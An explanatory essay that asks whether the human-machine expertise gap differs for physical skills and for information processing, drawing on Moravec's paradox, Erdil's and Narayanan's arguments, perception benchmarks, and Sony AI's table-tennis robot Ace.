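# Whether the gap between human and machine expertise differs for physical skills and for information processing

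## The claim that the two gaps differ in kind

Machines outperform people at a growing range of work with symbols and data, but they are still worse than people at much physical work. A chess program finds a grandmaster's move almost instantly, yet clearing the dinner table is still hard for a robot. Alper Canberk, a research director at Sunday Robotics, explained in a report by the television station WFTV that the robot has to find the dishwasher, remember where the plates are, and keep working after objects or whole rooms have left its camera's view. Startups were testing humanoid robots for home use by August 2026, but the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expected wider adoption to take years.

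An expertise gap is the difference in performance between the best humans and the best machines on the same task under stated conditions. Machines are better at chess, and humans are better at clearing tables. Some people think these gaps also differ in kind, because engineers can in principle build a machine that matches any physical skill, whereas no human can match a machine's speed, its memory, or the ease with which its owner can copy what it has learned onto another machine. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to give a computer adult-level performance on tests than a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He was comparing the difficulty of two engineering problems. The asymmetry claim goes further because it also asserts a limit on what humans can do.

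In this debate, a physical skill is one that a person or machine exercises by sensing and moving in the world, such as folding cloth or returning a ball. An information-processing task, such as playing chess or proving a theorem, has symbols or data as its inputs and outputs. The distinction has to be between kinds of input and output, because any physical skill also involves a great deal of computation. The problem Canberk describes is largely one of memory. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general-purpose language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems in November 2026, ahead of every dedicated robot architecture. If robots become more skilful through better information processing, the two gaps are less separate than the claim implies.

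### Four statements in one

The asymmetry claim bundles together four statements, and it is quite possible to accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. Humans lead in physical skills.
2. Engineering can close that lead.
3. Machines lead in information processing.
4. Humans cannot close that lead.

Statements about whether humans or machines lead rest on measurements of particular tasks at a particular date, and a new machine can suddenly end a human lead.

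The statements about closing a lead concern what is possible, so a single success is more conclusive than repeated failures. One robot that matches the best human at folding cloth is enough to show that machines can close the lead in that skill. Ten more years of clumsy robots would not show that they can't, since engineers might succeed in the eleventh. The claim about people is that they cannot catch up, so a single person who caught up with the best chess program would refute it, but no number of defeats strictly proves it. Defending that claim therefore takes an argument as well as a track record of defeats.

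The usual argument that engineering can close the human lead is that a human hand and brain are physical systems, so at least one arrangement of matter already has the skill, and nothing in physics prevents a built one from having it too. The psychologist Paul Fitts reasoned similarly in 1962. He thought that if researchers understood how a person performs a function, they would have a model for building a device that performs it as well or better, and that failure to build the device shows only that they do not yet understand the person. The argument is good, but its conclusion is weak, because it does not show that engineers will ever find the right arrangement, or that the result would be a robot made of motors and metal rather than something closer to living tissue.

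The argument that humans cannot close the machines' lead relies on limits that no amount of training removes. One is low throughput, where throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person selects among distinct task-relevant actions. How firm these limits are is an empirical question. The argument also assumes that the brain stays as it is.

### What "can" and "human" mean

Much of the disagreement comes from two words. One is "can", which has at least three meanings. Something may be possible in principle (physical law permits it, whatever the cost or date), feasible with known methods, or affordable.

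Flat-pack furniture separates these readings. People assemble it, so physical law permits the skill, but known methods do not yet achieve it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task assessment of robots for the research group Epoch AI, placed furniture assembly at the "early research stage" in February 2026. The closest demonstration Rivière and Denain found was a Berkeley robot that positioned planks of one type while a person drove all the screws. Price is a further obstacle even where a method exists. Rivière and Denain thought a robot that reliably folded laundry and cleaned would find a large consumer market at around $20,000, and they put the price of one leading humanoid, made by Figure, at $130,000.

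Forecasts about robots have nearly always concerned feasibility and price, and many have been wrong. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of them, including a Wall Street analyst's remark in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away and a South Korean minister's prediction in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. These errors don't count against the claim that machines can match physical skills in principle. That claim is very safe but rather uninformative, because it includes no date. Anyone who wants a date has to extrapolate. Playground projected in November 2026 that, if the pace since September held, the best system would by late 2027 complete 90% of the hardest tasks in a prominent test of physical robots, at a cost of about $12 a task. That projection is based on only three months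 of progress, which is a short baseline.

"Human" has three meanings too: a person with an unmodified brain and no computing tools, a person with tools, and a person with a modified brain. An unaided grandmaster loses to the strongest chess program, so the claim that humans cannot close the gap holds. A grandmaster with a phone running the same program can match it, so the claim fails, but only in a trivial sense, because the program is choosing the moves. Now suppose a surgeon could connect the program to the grandmaster's brain so closely that its moves came to mind as the grandmaster's own ideas. No known law of physics rules this out, so a human might close the gap in principle, but not with known methods, because no surgeon knows how to make such a connection.

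In its strict form, the asymmetry claim compares what machines could do in principle with what people can do unaided. Engineers may rebuild the machine without limit but may not modify the person, so part of the asymmetry comes from the definitions. A defender can reply that nearly everyone has an unmodified brain, and that people want to know how they themselves will compare. That seems fair. But a critic can ask for unlimited rebuilding to be allowed on both sides, and then the remaining difference is how easy each kind of system is to rebuild, which is a large difference but looks like one of degree.

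### Fitts's list of 1951

Attempts to divide skills between people and machines are older than modern computing. In 1951 Fitts edited a report on air traffic control in the United States that included advice on which jobs to give to controllers and which to equipment. Its eleven comparisons of people and machines are now known as the Fitts list. Machines of the day were better at five things: quick response combined with great and precise force, repetitive routine work, brief storage followed by complete erasure, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. Machines still lead in all of these. People were better at the other six, but much has changed in those areas since.

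| Human advantage in 1951 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Moved: instruments register single photons |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Moved for many fixed tests, such as matching faces; not for acting in a cluttered room |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Still human in most physical work |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Storage moved outright, recall mostly |
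| Reasoning inductively | Largely moved: machine learning infers rules from examples |
| Exercising judgment | Disputed, and dependent on the setting |

The divided entries matter most for the claim that the two gaps differ in kind. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five of Anthropic's Claude models the same six everyday situations twice, once as written hypotheticals and once as tasks for a simulated robot that the models controlled. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this figure doesn't show how often such failures would occur in ordinary use. But because the same models were tested in both formats, the comparison still shows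 that perception and judgment that work in text can fail when a model has to see and move.

People still do the improvising for a related reason. Rivière and Denain identify transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining, as the main bottleneck in robotics. Most of the demonstrations they reviewed showed robots tuned to specific tasks in specific settings.

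None of the six human advantages in the 1951 list is a manual skill. They all involve sensing, remembering or thinking, and its authors deliberately left out pilots' handling skills as outside their purpose. By contrast, the first machine advantage listed is fast and forceful movement. Read as a claim about physical work and information work, the list is nearly the reverse of today's picture.

Machines have long beaten people at physical tasks that depend on strength, speed or repetition. According to the 1951 report, a person needs more than a tenth of a second to begin moving a control after a signal, and pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took about a second and a half to start correcting the aircraft by its instruments. Rivière and Denain report that Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot now unloads heavy boxes in warehouses, apparently faster than people do. The human lead is roughly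 limited to dexterous work with varied objects in places that nobody has arranged for a robot.

Fitts and his colleagues cautioned that they could not foresee what machines engineers would later build, and in 1962 Fitts called the attempt somewhat misleading. Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that the comparison itself favours machines, because once people can describe a human function in a machine's terms, they can build a machine to perform it. Researchers have since turned towards methods that shift tasks between person and machine as conditions change. According to *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024), they did so because machines took over some of the traditional human advantages. But designers still used the list and its variants more than any other technique for dividing up tasks when Older and colleagues reviewed practice in 1997.

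Economists still draw up something similar. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, split the work of nearly 900 occupations into 99,157 subtasks and had language models rate each one. One question was whether a person keeps the advantage because the subtask needs physical presence, interpersonal trust, institutional or legal authority, or tacit expert judgment. Physical presence is now on the human side, though the human column of 1951 had no counterpart to it. Trust and authority are not really matters of expertise. If the law requires a licensed person's signature, a more skilful machine does not change that, so a measure of the expertise gap should exclude such cases. The ratings are also language models' opinions about what AI can do, not measurements of it.

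### How to measure a gap

Measuring either gap requires comparing the best human with the best machine on the same task under the same conditions. Each requirement is easy to break without anyone noticing.

People sometimes do part of a machine's task without saying so, which changes the task. Rivière and Denain describe a cooking robot whose ingredients people had already peeled and cut, so its job was different from that of a chef who starts with whole onions.

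Conditions include practice, time limits, outside help and how familiar the setting is. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows how to keep these the same for every competitor. Each language model controlled the same simulated humanoid on the same ten tasks, practised each task five times, and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then scored in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. The household contest of the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, held in a Beijing apartment, had comparable rules for physical robots. Tao (2026) reports in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* that 38 teams faced the same chores, lost points for collisions and dropped items, and had to break off partway to take in a parcel. If a human stepped in, the judges treated the whole run as remote control and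 halved its weighting. Both designs compare robots with robots, so the Beijing organisers would have to enter a skilled housekeeper under the same rules to measure an expertise gap.

The size of the gap also depends on which human the machine is compared with. Estimates of robot speed often use an average worker. Rivière and Denain, for example, put Figure's package-sorting robot at about a quarter of an average worker's pace. The gap would be wider if the robot were compared with the best sorter in the building. The choice of unit can even change who is ahead. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks each item at close to human speed, but it takes no breaks, so it picks more items than a person over a long shift.

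A demonstration video meets none of these requirements. Its makers choose which attempt to show, and they can cut it, speed it up (by up to ten times in some bedroom-tidying footage) or film the one lock on which the robot has practised. Even long, honest footage leaves out the failure rate. In September 2026 Figure released about four hours of video of its Helix 2.5 model tidying rooms, making beds and folding towels in homes new to it. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 智东西, praised the robot's precision but noted that folding four towels took more than five minutes. Figure also published a score from its own tests in 30 such homes, where the robot completed 56% of its trials. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the tests gave no partial credit, and a trial failed automatically if a human had to intervene for safety. The score is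 far more informative than the footage, but measuring an expertise gap would also require testing a skilled person in the same rooms, with the same towels and pass mark.

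## Moravec's paradox and the dispute over it

In his book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily manage tasks such as intelligence tests and draughts, but that giving them the skills of a one-year-old was "difficult or impossible". Early AI researchers had expected the reverse. They worked on chess and logic because they thought these were the hardest things a mind does, and many assumed that seeing and walking would soon follow.

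Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving the nerve circuits for sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both superbly without noticing any effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and argued that it isn't all that difficult in itself, but people find it difficult because they are not yet good at it.

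By "difficult or impossible", Moravec meant for the computers of his day, not permanently. In the same book, he forecast that a $10,000 computer would have the power of a human brain by about 2020 or 2030, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

### A claim about order and cost

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it does work similar to that of robot vision programs. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina,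 so Moravec put its equivalent at 100 million MIPS.

The least certain step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. In 1988 he had scaled by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got a figure a tenth as large. He also checked the later estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measure of that fraction, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

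Moravec's figures explain the paradox rather well, even if they are off by a factor of ten or a hundred. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS. Moravec estimated that a person doing step-by-step calculation manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, because the brain did not evolve for it. A 1-MIPS computer was therefore over a million times faster than a person at arithmetic, yet it had only a thousandth of the power needed to match one retina. Seeing takes far more computation than arithmetic does, and people have hardware for it, so the paradox can be explained without supposing that seeing involves something computers inherently lack.

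Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and machine capability as a flood slowly covering it. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. He therefore understood the paradox as a claim about the order in which machines would catch up and how difficult that would be, not about whether they could.

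Moravec also came close to stating the other half of the asymmetry claim. He wrote that a 100-million-MIPS computer could imitate a person, but not the reverse. In a 1999 article, *Rise of the Robots*, he added that the rare people with a gift for mental arithmetic calculate perhaps 100 times as fast as the average person, whereas computers are millions or billions of times faster. On this account, both gaps arise because the brain is a special-purpose machine and a computer is a general-purpose one. A computer with enough power can therefore take on the brain's specialities, but the brain cannot take on the computer's.

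Moravec's forecasts of when robots would gain certain abilities did badly. He expected robots as big as people to be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish by 2010, and robots to have human intellectual abilities by 2040. To his credit, he also said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some skill once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. That may already have happened. By one estimate, a single Nvidia H100, a chip used in AI data centres, is about as fast as a brain in raw processing, yet robots still struggle to clear a table. Moravec could fairly reply that his figure assumed very efficient programs, which nobody has yet written, but then computing power alone no longer explains why robots still lack some skills.

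### What evolution tuned

The estimate for the H100 comes from Ege Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), written when he was a researcher at Epoch AI. Erdil thinks Moravec was right to look to evolution, but that a skill's age alone is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Basic communication, for instance, is an old skill, yet computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do. Erdil starts his revision by asking what evolution could have tuned at all.

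The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes. (Erdil's figure of 400 megabytes looks too low, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and recording the strength of each in a single byte would take 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times what the genome can hold. Moravec made a similar comparison in 1998, noting that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the links among its hundred thousand neurons, but a human's is too small to do the same. The comparison rules out inheriting trillions of individually adjusted connections, but not an inborn layout, because a short set of instructions can produce a large, regular structure.

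Each person's brain therefore learns most of its connection strengths during life. Evolution shaped the brain's layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts. In machine-learning terms, evolution produced the network design and the training procedure, while the training itself happens during life.

Erdil then asks why people still beat machines at anything. He attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. Current AI systems roughly match or exceed the brain in computing power and learn from much more data, so he concludes that the brain must have better algorithms wherever people are still ahead. A language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complicated questions about them with reasonable accuracy, so the brain's algorithms are not better for every task.

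Erdil argues that the brain's algorithms should be best for skills that are old and that mattered greatly for survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage in a species whose other members are bad at it. The general reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees was useful but is too recent for selection to have refined it much.

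Erdil also uses this to explain why the paradox seems surprising. People end up much alike in traits that have been under strong selection for a long time. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are above the median, so they rate chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling their muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the opposite, so he proposes as a rule of thumb that the wider the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training, the sooner machines should automate the task.

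This argument risks being circular. If evolution had quickly found the best possible design for vision, millions more years would have added nothing, and the age of the skill would not matter. Erdil recognizes this, and one of his reasons for thinking that more time did help is that AI systems perform poorly on such tasks, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. He acknowledges that this evidence isn't decisive.

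Variation between people is a more independent sign, but it is hard to measure fairly because nearly everyone has had a lifetime of practice at picking up cups, while hardly anyone has practised plumbing. It also doesn't separate physical skills from information processing. People who train equally hard at a sport still differ a great deal, so by Erdil's rule a machine might master a competitive sport before it can tidy a bedroom. Yet nearly everyone can understand an obvious joke, which is purely a language task.

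### The forecasts two years on

In December 2024, Erdil expected machines to take over the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science relatively early, along with software engineering, writing novels, composing music, and parts of senior management. He expected them to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers, and surgeons because those jobs demand dexterity.

By late 2026, AI did seem to be changing information work before physical work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems had won gold-medal results at a world programming final and contributed to computer-checked progress on a famous mathematical problem. It also notes that the same class of models often fails to complete long pieces of office or research work, so neither research nor software work as a whole occupation can be called automated. Physical trades have changed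 much less. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) observed in September that virtually all visible AI progress was in work that can be done inside a computer, and that robotics had no equivalent of ChatGPT for the public to try. Robots cannot yet assemble flat-pack furniture, so they are unlikely to replace plumbers soon.

This is only modest support for the theory. By December 2024 language models were already writing code and no robot was fixing pipes, so the forecast largely extended a visible trend. Other explanations also predict the same order. Software engineers have put far more worked examples online than plumbers have, and Erdil himself lists data as a second cause. A better test would be a task with little variation between people and abundant data, or one with wide variation and hardly any data, because the two explanations make different predictions in those cases.

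Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied the idea to the whole US labour market. He had language models score about 19,000 job tasks for variation in human performance, tacit knowledge (knowledge people use but cannot fully put into words), available data, and how far the brain's algorithms are ahead of those of machines. The resulting index ranked management, scientific and technical jobs as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least. It correlates at 0.72 with an earlier index that also relied on a language model's ratings, which is some evidence that such ratings are consistent. However, like the ratings that Dominski and colleagues collected, they are not measurements. Schaal's index gives the implications of Erdil's theory for each job, and confirming them will require seeing which jobs are actually automated.

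### Two missing quadrants

Many people have taken the paradox to mean that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and the reverse, which is a broader claim than Moravec made. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that this version is neither true nor useful. He points out that nobody had tested it. A test would require measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, and plotting one against the other.

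He thinks the pattern seems obvious only because AI researchers discuss only some kinds of task. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and programmers handle them routinely without remarking on them. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered ancient scripts, and serious researchers mostly avoid these because they expect no progress. Researchers instead discuss tasks like playing football, which show them what AI still lacks, and tasks like searching the web, where machines are so useful that companies invest heavily in them.

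Invented scores show how strong this effect can be. Suppose someone rates eight tasks from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard):

| Task | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a photograph is dark or bright | 1 | 2 |
| Play noughts and crosses | 2 | 1 |
| Clear a dinner table | 1 | 8 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 9 |
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers | 8 | 1 |
| Find one phrase in a million pages | 9 | 2 |
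| Decipher a lost script | 8 | 9 |
| Predict next year's hit songs | 9 | 8 |

Across all eight tasks in the table, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is exactly zero, so knowing one does not help predict the other. Leaving out the first two tasks as too dull to mention and the last two as hopeless changes the correlation to −0.96, a nearly perfect inverse relationship that comes entirely from the choice of tasks.

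Made-up numbers can show that selection could produce the pattern, but not what the real correlation is, and there may not be a single real correlation. No complete list of tasks exists, and anyone who drew one up would have to decide whether folding shirts, towels and socks counts as one task or three. Dividing household chores into more tasks would lower the correlation, while dividing simple office calculations into more tasks would raise it. This is a problem for any claim that the paradox is true or false of tasks in general.

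Narayanan's objection defeats the slogan, but a person can accept it and still believe what Moravec wrote in 1988. Moravec compared two kinds of skill, those tested by formal tests and those infants use to perceive and move. In the table, clearing and folding are harder for machines than multiplying, even though the overall correlation is zero.

### Where difficulty does line up

Researchers have since compared human and machine difficulty on particular sets of tasks, but nobody has sampled the full range of tasks. Their results seem to conflict at first.

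*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) covers five families of puzzle, including sudoku, mazes and Minesweeper. Within each family, the puzzles that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72 depending on the model. These correlations are about as high as those between models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found a similar pattern for AI agents on long computer tasks. Of the tasks that people rated hard, 76% were also hard for the agents, compared with 44% of those that people rated easy. The easy tasks that were hard for agents tended to require quick reactions to what was on the screen, or checking across text and images.

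Kelly and colleagues at Google grouped simple questions into 19 types and compared how accurately people and models answered each type. The correlation was −0.64, so the models tended to do better on the types that people did worse on. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest types for people and among the hardest for the models.

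The way questions were selected explains some of this. A question was included only if at least one of five AI models failed it at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers judged that ordinary people could solve it easily and that a leading model would look absurd for failing it. These rules exclude questions that are easy for both people and models or hard for both, much as in Narayanan's argument, and also those that are hard only for people. A negative correlation in such a sample is therefore weak evidence about tasks in general.

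But selection probably isn't the full explanation, because the puzzle study and the Google study compared different things. A sudoku with fewer clues is harder for both people and machines because they must work through more possibilities, but that comparison stays within one kind of task. Kelly and colleagues compared different kinds of task, where difficulty depends on which abilities each system has. *CogToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about what other people think and feel, contains both patterns. Most of its tasks were about equally hard for people and models, but in one cluster the human experts agreed every time and the models scored below 30%. Difficulty for people may therefore be a decent guide to difficulty for machines within a family of tasks but a poor one between families, which is the comparison Moravec made.

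### Is reasoning a separate skill?

Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec called reasoning easy for computers, he had in mind 1970s programs like STRIPS, which worked out the order in which to stack blocks. These programs did well with a complete set of fixed rules but broke down in real situations, where reasoning needs common sense. Common sense is supposed to be hard for AI, so reasoning wasn't easy for AI either. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the abilities that animal brains developed first.

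He offers two other explanations for why AI reasons well in some areas and badly in others. One is that a machine can check its own answers only in some areas. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from each result, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good. The other is that AI is limited by existing knowledge, so a medical AI has to work with what medicine has discovered so far, just as a doctor does. In January 2026 he wrote that nobody had yet worked out how to build AI whose reasoning could replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research. He also called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, though he allowed that he could be wrong and that a breakthrough could come the next day.

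By September, AI had contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, which is hard to reconcile with the word "myth". Nobody could have got that far by searching through moves as Deep Blue did. The idea that reasoning depends on animal-like abilities also looks weaker, because a system can evidently become very good at mathematical and symbolic questions while remaining unreliable on questions about pictures. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was consistently right on 97.5% of the groups of mathematical and symbolic questions, but on only 70% of the groups about the contents of pictures.

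Narayanan could say that these systems are nothing like STRIPS, because they learned from a vast amount of human writing and perhaps picked up much of the common sense that the older programs lacked. His explanation, based on how easily answers can be checked, has held up well over the year. Proofs are the ideal case for it because software can verify every step, so mathematics is closer to chess than it might seem, while legal argument is not. The results in mathematics refute the idea of a general limit on machine reasoning, but they don't show whether machines will do equally well on open-ended tasks, where nobody can quickly tell a right answer from a wrong one.

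### Sight after 2012

Narayanan argues that the paradox makes people too impressed by AI's reasoning and too complacent about its progress in perception and movement. His example is computer vision, which people used to cite as a prime case of something that stays hard for machines. Around 2012 and 2013, programs for recognising objects in photographs suddenly became much better. They used deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns from examples. Most of the ideas dated from before *Mind Children*, but the method became practical only when researchers began training the networks on graphics chips. Narayanan warns that robotics could improve just as suddenly.

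The episode counts against the slogan but fits Moravec's own account quite well. He had said that machine perception needed cheap computing power, which the graphics chips supplied. If anything, the episode counts against Erdil's view, since sight is as old and as valuable for survival as any human skill, yet machines matched people at part of it before they could write a decent paragraph.

Naming the main object in a photograph is close to a closed task, with a fixed list of labels and answers that are quick to check. People use their eyes for much more than that, and machines are still uneven at these other tasks. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

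On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Under a stricter standard, a model passes a family only if it answers all four of its questions correctly on all four tries. The best five passed an average of 86% of families, and the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%.

Small lapses lower the strict score sharply. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four of those runs, picked at random, would all be correct. If a model was right *c* times out of six, the chance is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. One error in six gives 5/15, so a model that slips once on a single question loses two thirds of its credit for the whole family. GPT-6.2 Astra's main problem, however, is now the 2% or so of questions that it fails practically every time, rather than occasional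 slips. It got 97.8% of questions right on one try and only slightly more, 97.9%, right at least once in four.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in the image, or miscounted. Some majority was to be expected, since 58% of the questions included an image. A language model classified the errors, but a second model put the share at 72%. It is more telling that longer reasoning hardly helped on questions about pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort increased its consistency on these questions from 67% to 70%, compared with an increase from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions. If a model has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts.

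GPT-6 Astra, which got 96.8% on a single try in the Google test, did much worse on *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. It solved 65.6% of them within three tries, the best result among eight models, and no model solved more than 27.5% of one group of counting questions. The scores differ partly because Su and colleagues removed the questions that models had already mastered. Both teams looked for weaknesses, so their tests show that these exist and where they lie, but not how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) supports this with a third set of questions, on which visual perception caused 53% of failures and abstract reasoning 5%.

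People are no longer ahead at everything in these tests. The people Kelly and colleagues recruited, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the 136 original questions correctly. The best models scored higher on a single try, even though the researchers had kept only original questions that at least three of four people solved. People also make careless mistakes, and the researchers did not ask them the same question sixteen times. The human lead in vision now seems limited to particular operations, such as counting objects that partly hide one another.

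These operations matter for the asymmetry claim because answering a question about a picture is an information-processing task that requires no physical movement. Yet it is effortless for people and difficult for machines, as Moravec said of physical skills. He distinguished old skills from new ones, and that distinction doesn't match the one between physical skills and information processing.

Driving takes both physical skill and information processing, since a driver has to see, predict and steer. Narayanan writes that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers, though he gives no crash rates. He is comparing the cars with drivers in general, including tired and drunk ones, not with the best human driver. He cites the cars mainly to show how slowly a working technology spreads. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and many people are only now noticing.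 *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) repeated the point in November, arguing that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI capabilities.

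## Table tennis: a robot that beats professionals

Table tennis allows a stricter comparison than driving because players keep score and world rankings show how good each human opponent is. O'Brien (2026), in *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, also describes competing with skilled athletes at split-second speed as harder in some ways than running a half-marathon, which a humanoid robot did in Beijing in April 2026, beating the human world record.

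Engineers have been building table tennis robots since 1983. According to Sony AI (2026), a research division of the Japanese electronics company Sony, most of these robots only kept up cooperative rallies, and none got past amateur level in competition. Sony AI's robot arm, Ace, has now beaten professionals in matches under competition rules.

### One return

Nine cameras around the court photograph the ball 200 times a second so that the robot can locate it. Each camera's image gives a line from the camera towards the ball, and the ball is where those lines meet. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes the resulting position as accurate to the millimetre.

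To predict the shot, Ace needs to know the ball's spin as well as its position, because spin bends the ball's flight and changes its bounce. Ace measures the spin with three event cameras, which swivelling mirrors keep aimed at the ball. Each pixel of an event camera responds only when its brightness changes, whereas an ordinary camera takes whole pictures at regular intervals, so an event camera can follow movement that would blur in a photograph. The software works out the spin from the movement of the logo on the ball, up to 700 times a second. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* reports a delay of 10.2 milliseconds from light reaching the sensors to an estimate of the ball's state.

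The policy, a neural network, then turns the estimate into motor commands. These commands carry out the kind of stroke that another part of the software has already selected, such as topspin to the left. The policy issues new commands 1,000 times a second, so it can correct the swing while the ball is still in the air.

The arm has eight joints, two that slide and six that rotate. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, told Dunham (2026) that competitive shots need at least eight: three to put the racket in the right place, two to angle it, and three to give the shot its speed and strength.

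Latency is the delay between an event and a system's response to it. Ace's total latency is 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 milliseconds for elite human players. Seeing takes about half of Ace's time, and deciding and starting to move take the rest. A ball travelling at 20 metres a second, which hard shots exceed, covers 40 centimetres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres during a person's, which is more than the 2.74-metre length of the table. Someone who waits to see a smash before reacting will often be too late, even though air resistance slows the ball and players often stand well back.

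People therefore have to anticipate, partly by reading the opponent. Ace needs to do this much less, and it gives its opponents few cues. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to Ace in December 2025, said she could not sense which shots it disliked, because it showed no reactions.

### Training in simulation

Dürr told O'Brien that nobody could program a robot by hand to play table tennis. His team used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually adjusts itself to increase that reward. Ace learned all its rally strokes in simulation, and the engineers then ran the trained program on the physical arm without retraining it. This step, called sim-to-real transfer, often fails because a program can rely on details that are wrong in the simulation.

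The simulated shots start from recordings of people playing, so Ace practised against the kinds of ball that people hit. It did not copy their strokes, and Dürr thinks this is why it reacts differently from human players and surprises them.

A second network, the critic, helped train the policy by estimating how promising each situation was. The critic had perfect information about the simulated ball, which no sensor could provide in a real match, while the policy received only realistic sensor readings. Trained this way, the policy learned to combine those readings and anticipate the ball's path without anyone specifying how. Dürr had not expected this to work on a physical robot.

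The simulation also has to predict accurately how the ball flies, bounces off the table and leaves the racket. For each, the engineers combine equations from physics with a learned correction, and they have improved both with data from matches. For example, when stronger opponents hit harder smashes, the engineers discovered that their model overestimated air resistance and so predicted that the ball would drop sooner than it did. With a better model, the robot could play harder hitters and collect data on faster balls. Some errors remain. When Ace returns an extreme smash, a stroke that lands the ball on the table in simulation can send the real ball too far.

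The rules of chess are a perfect simulation of chess, so chess programs don't have this problem. Ace's engineers can only approximate the physical world, and they also need strong human players to show them what professional shots are like. That makes progress slower than in a board game, but Ace still improved quickly.

The engineers handled serves separately. A server does not have to react to an opponent's shot, so software can search for good serves in advance. For the first matches, the engineers searched for serves with high spin and speed using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes a more efficient replacement, Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of what makes a serve competitive, then tries serves that score well in the model and differ from earlier ones.

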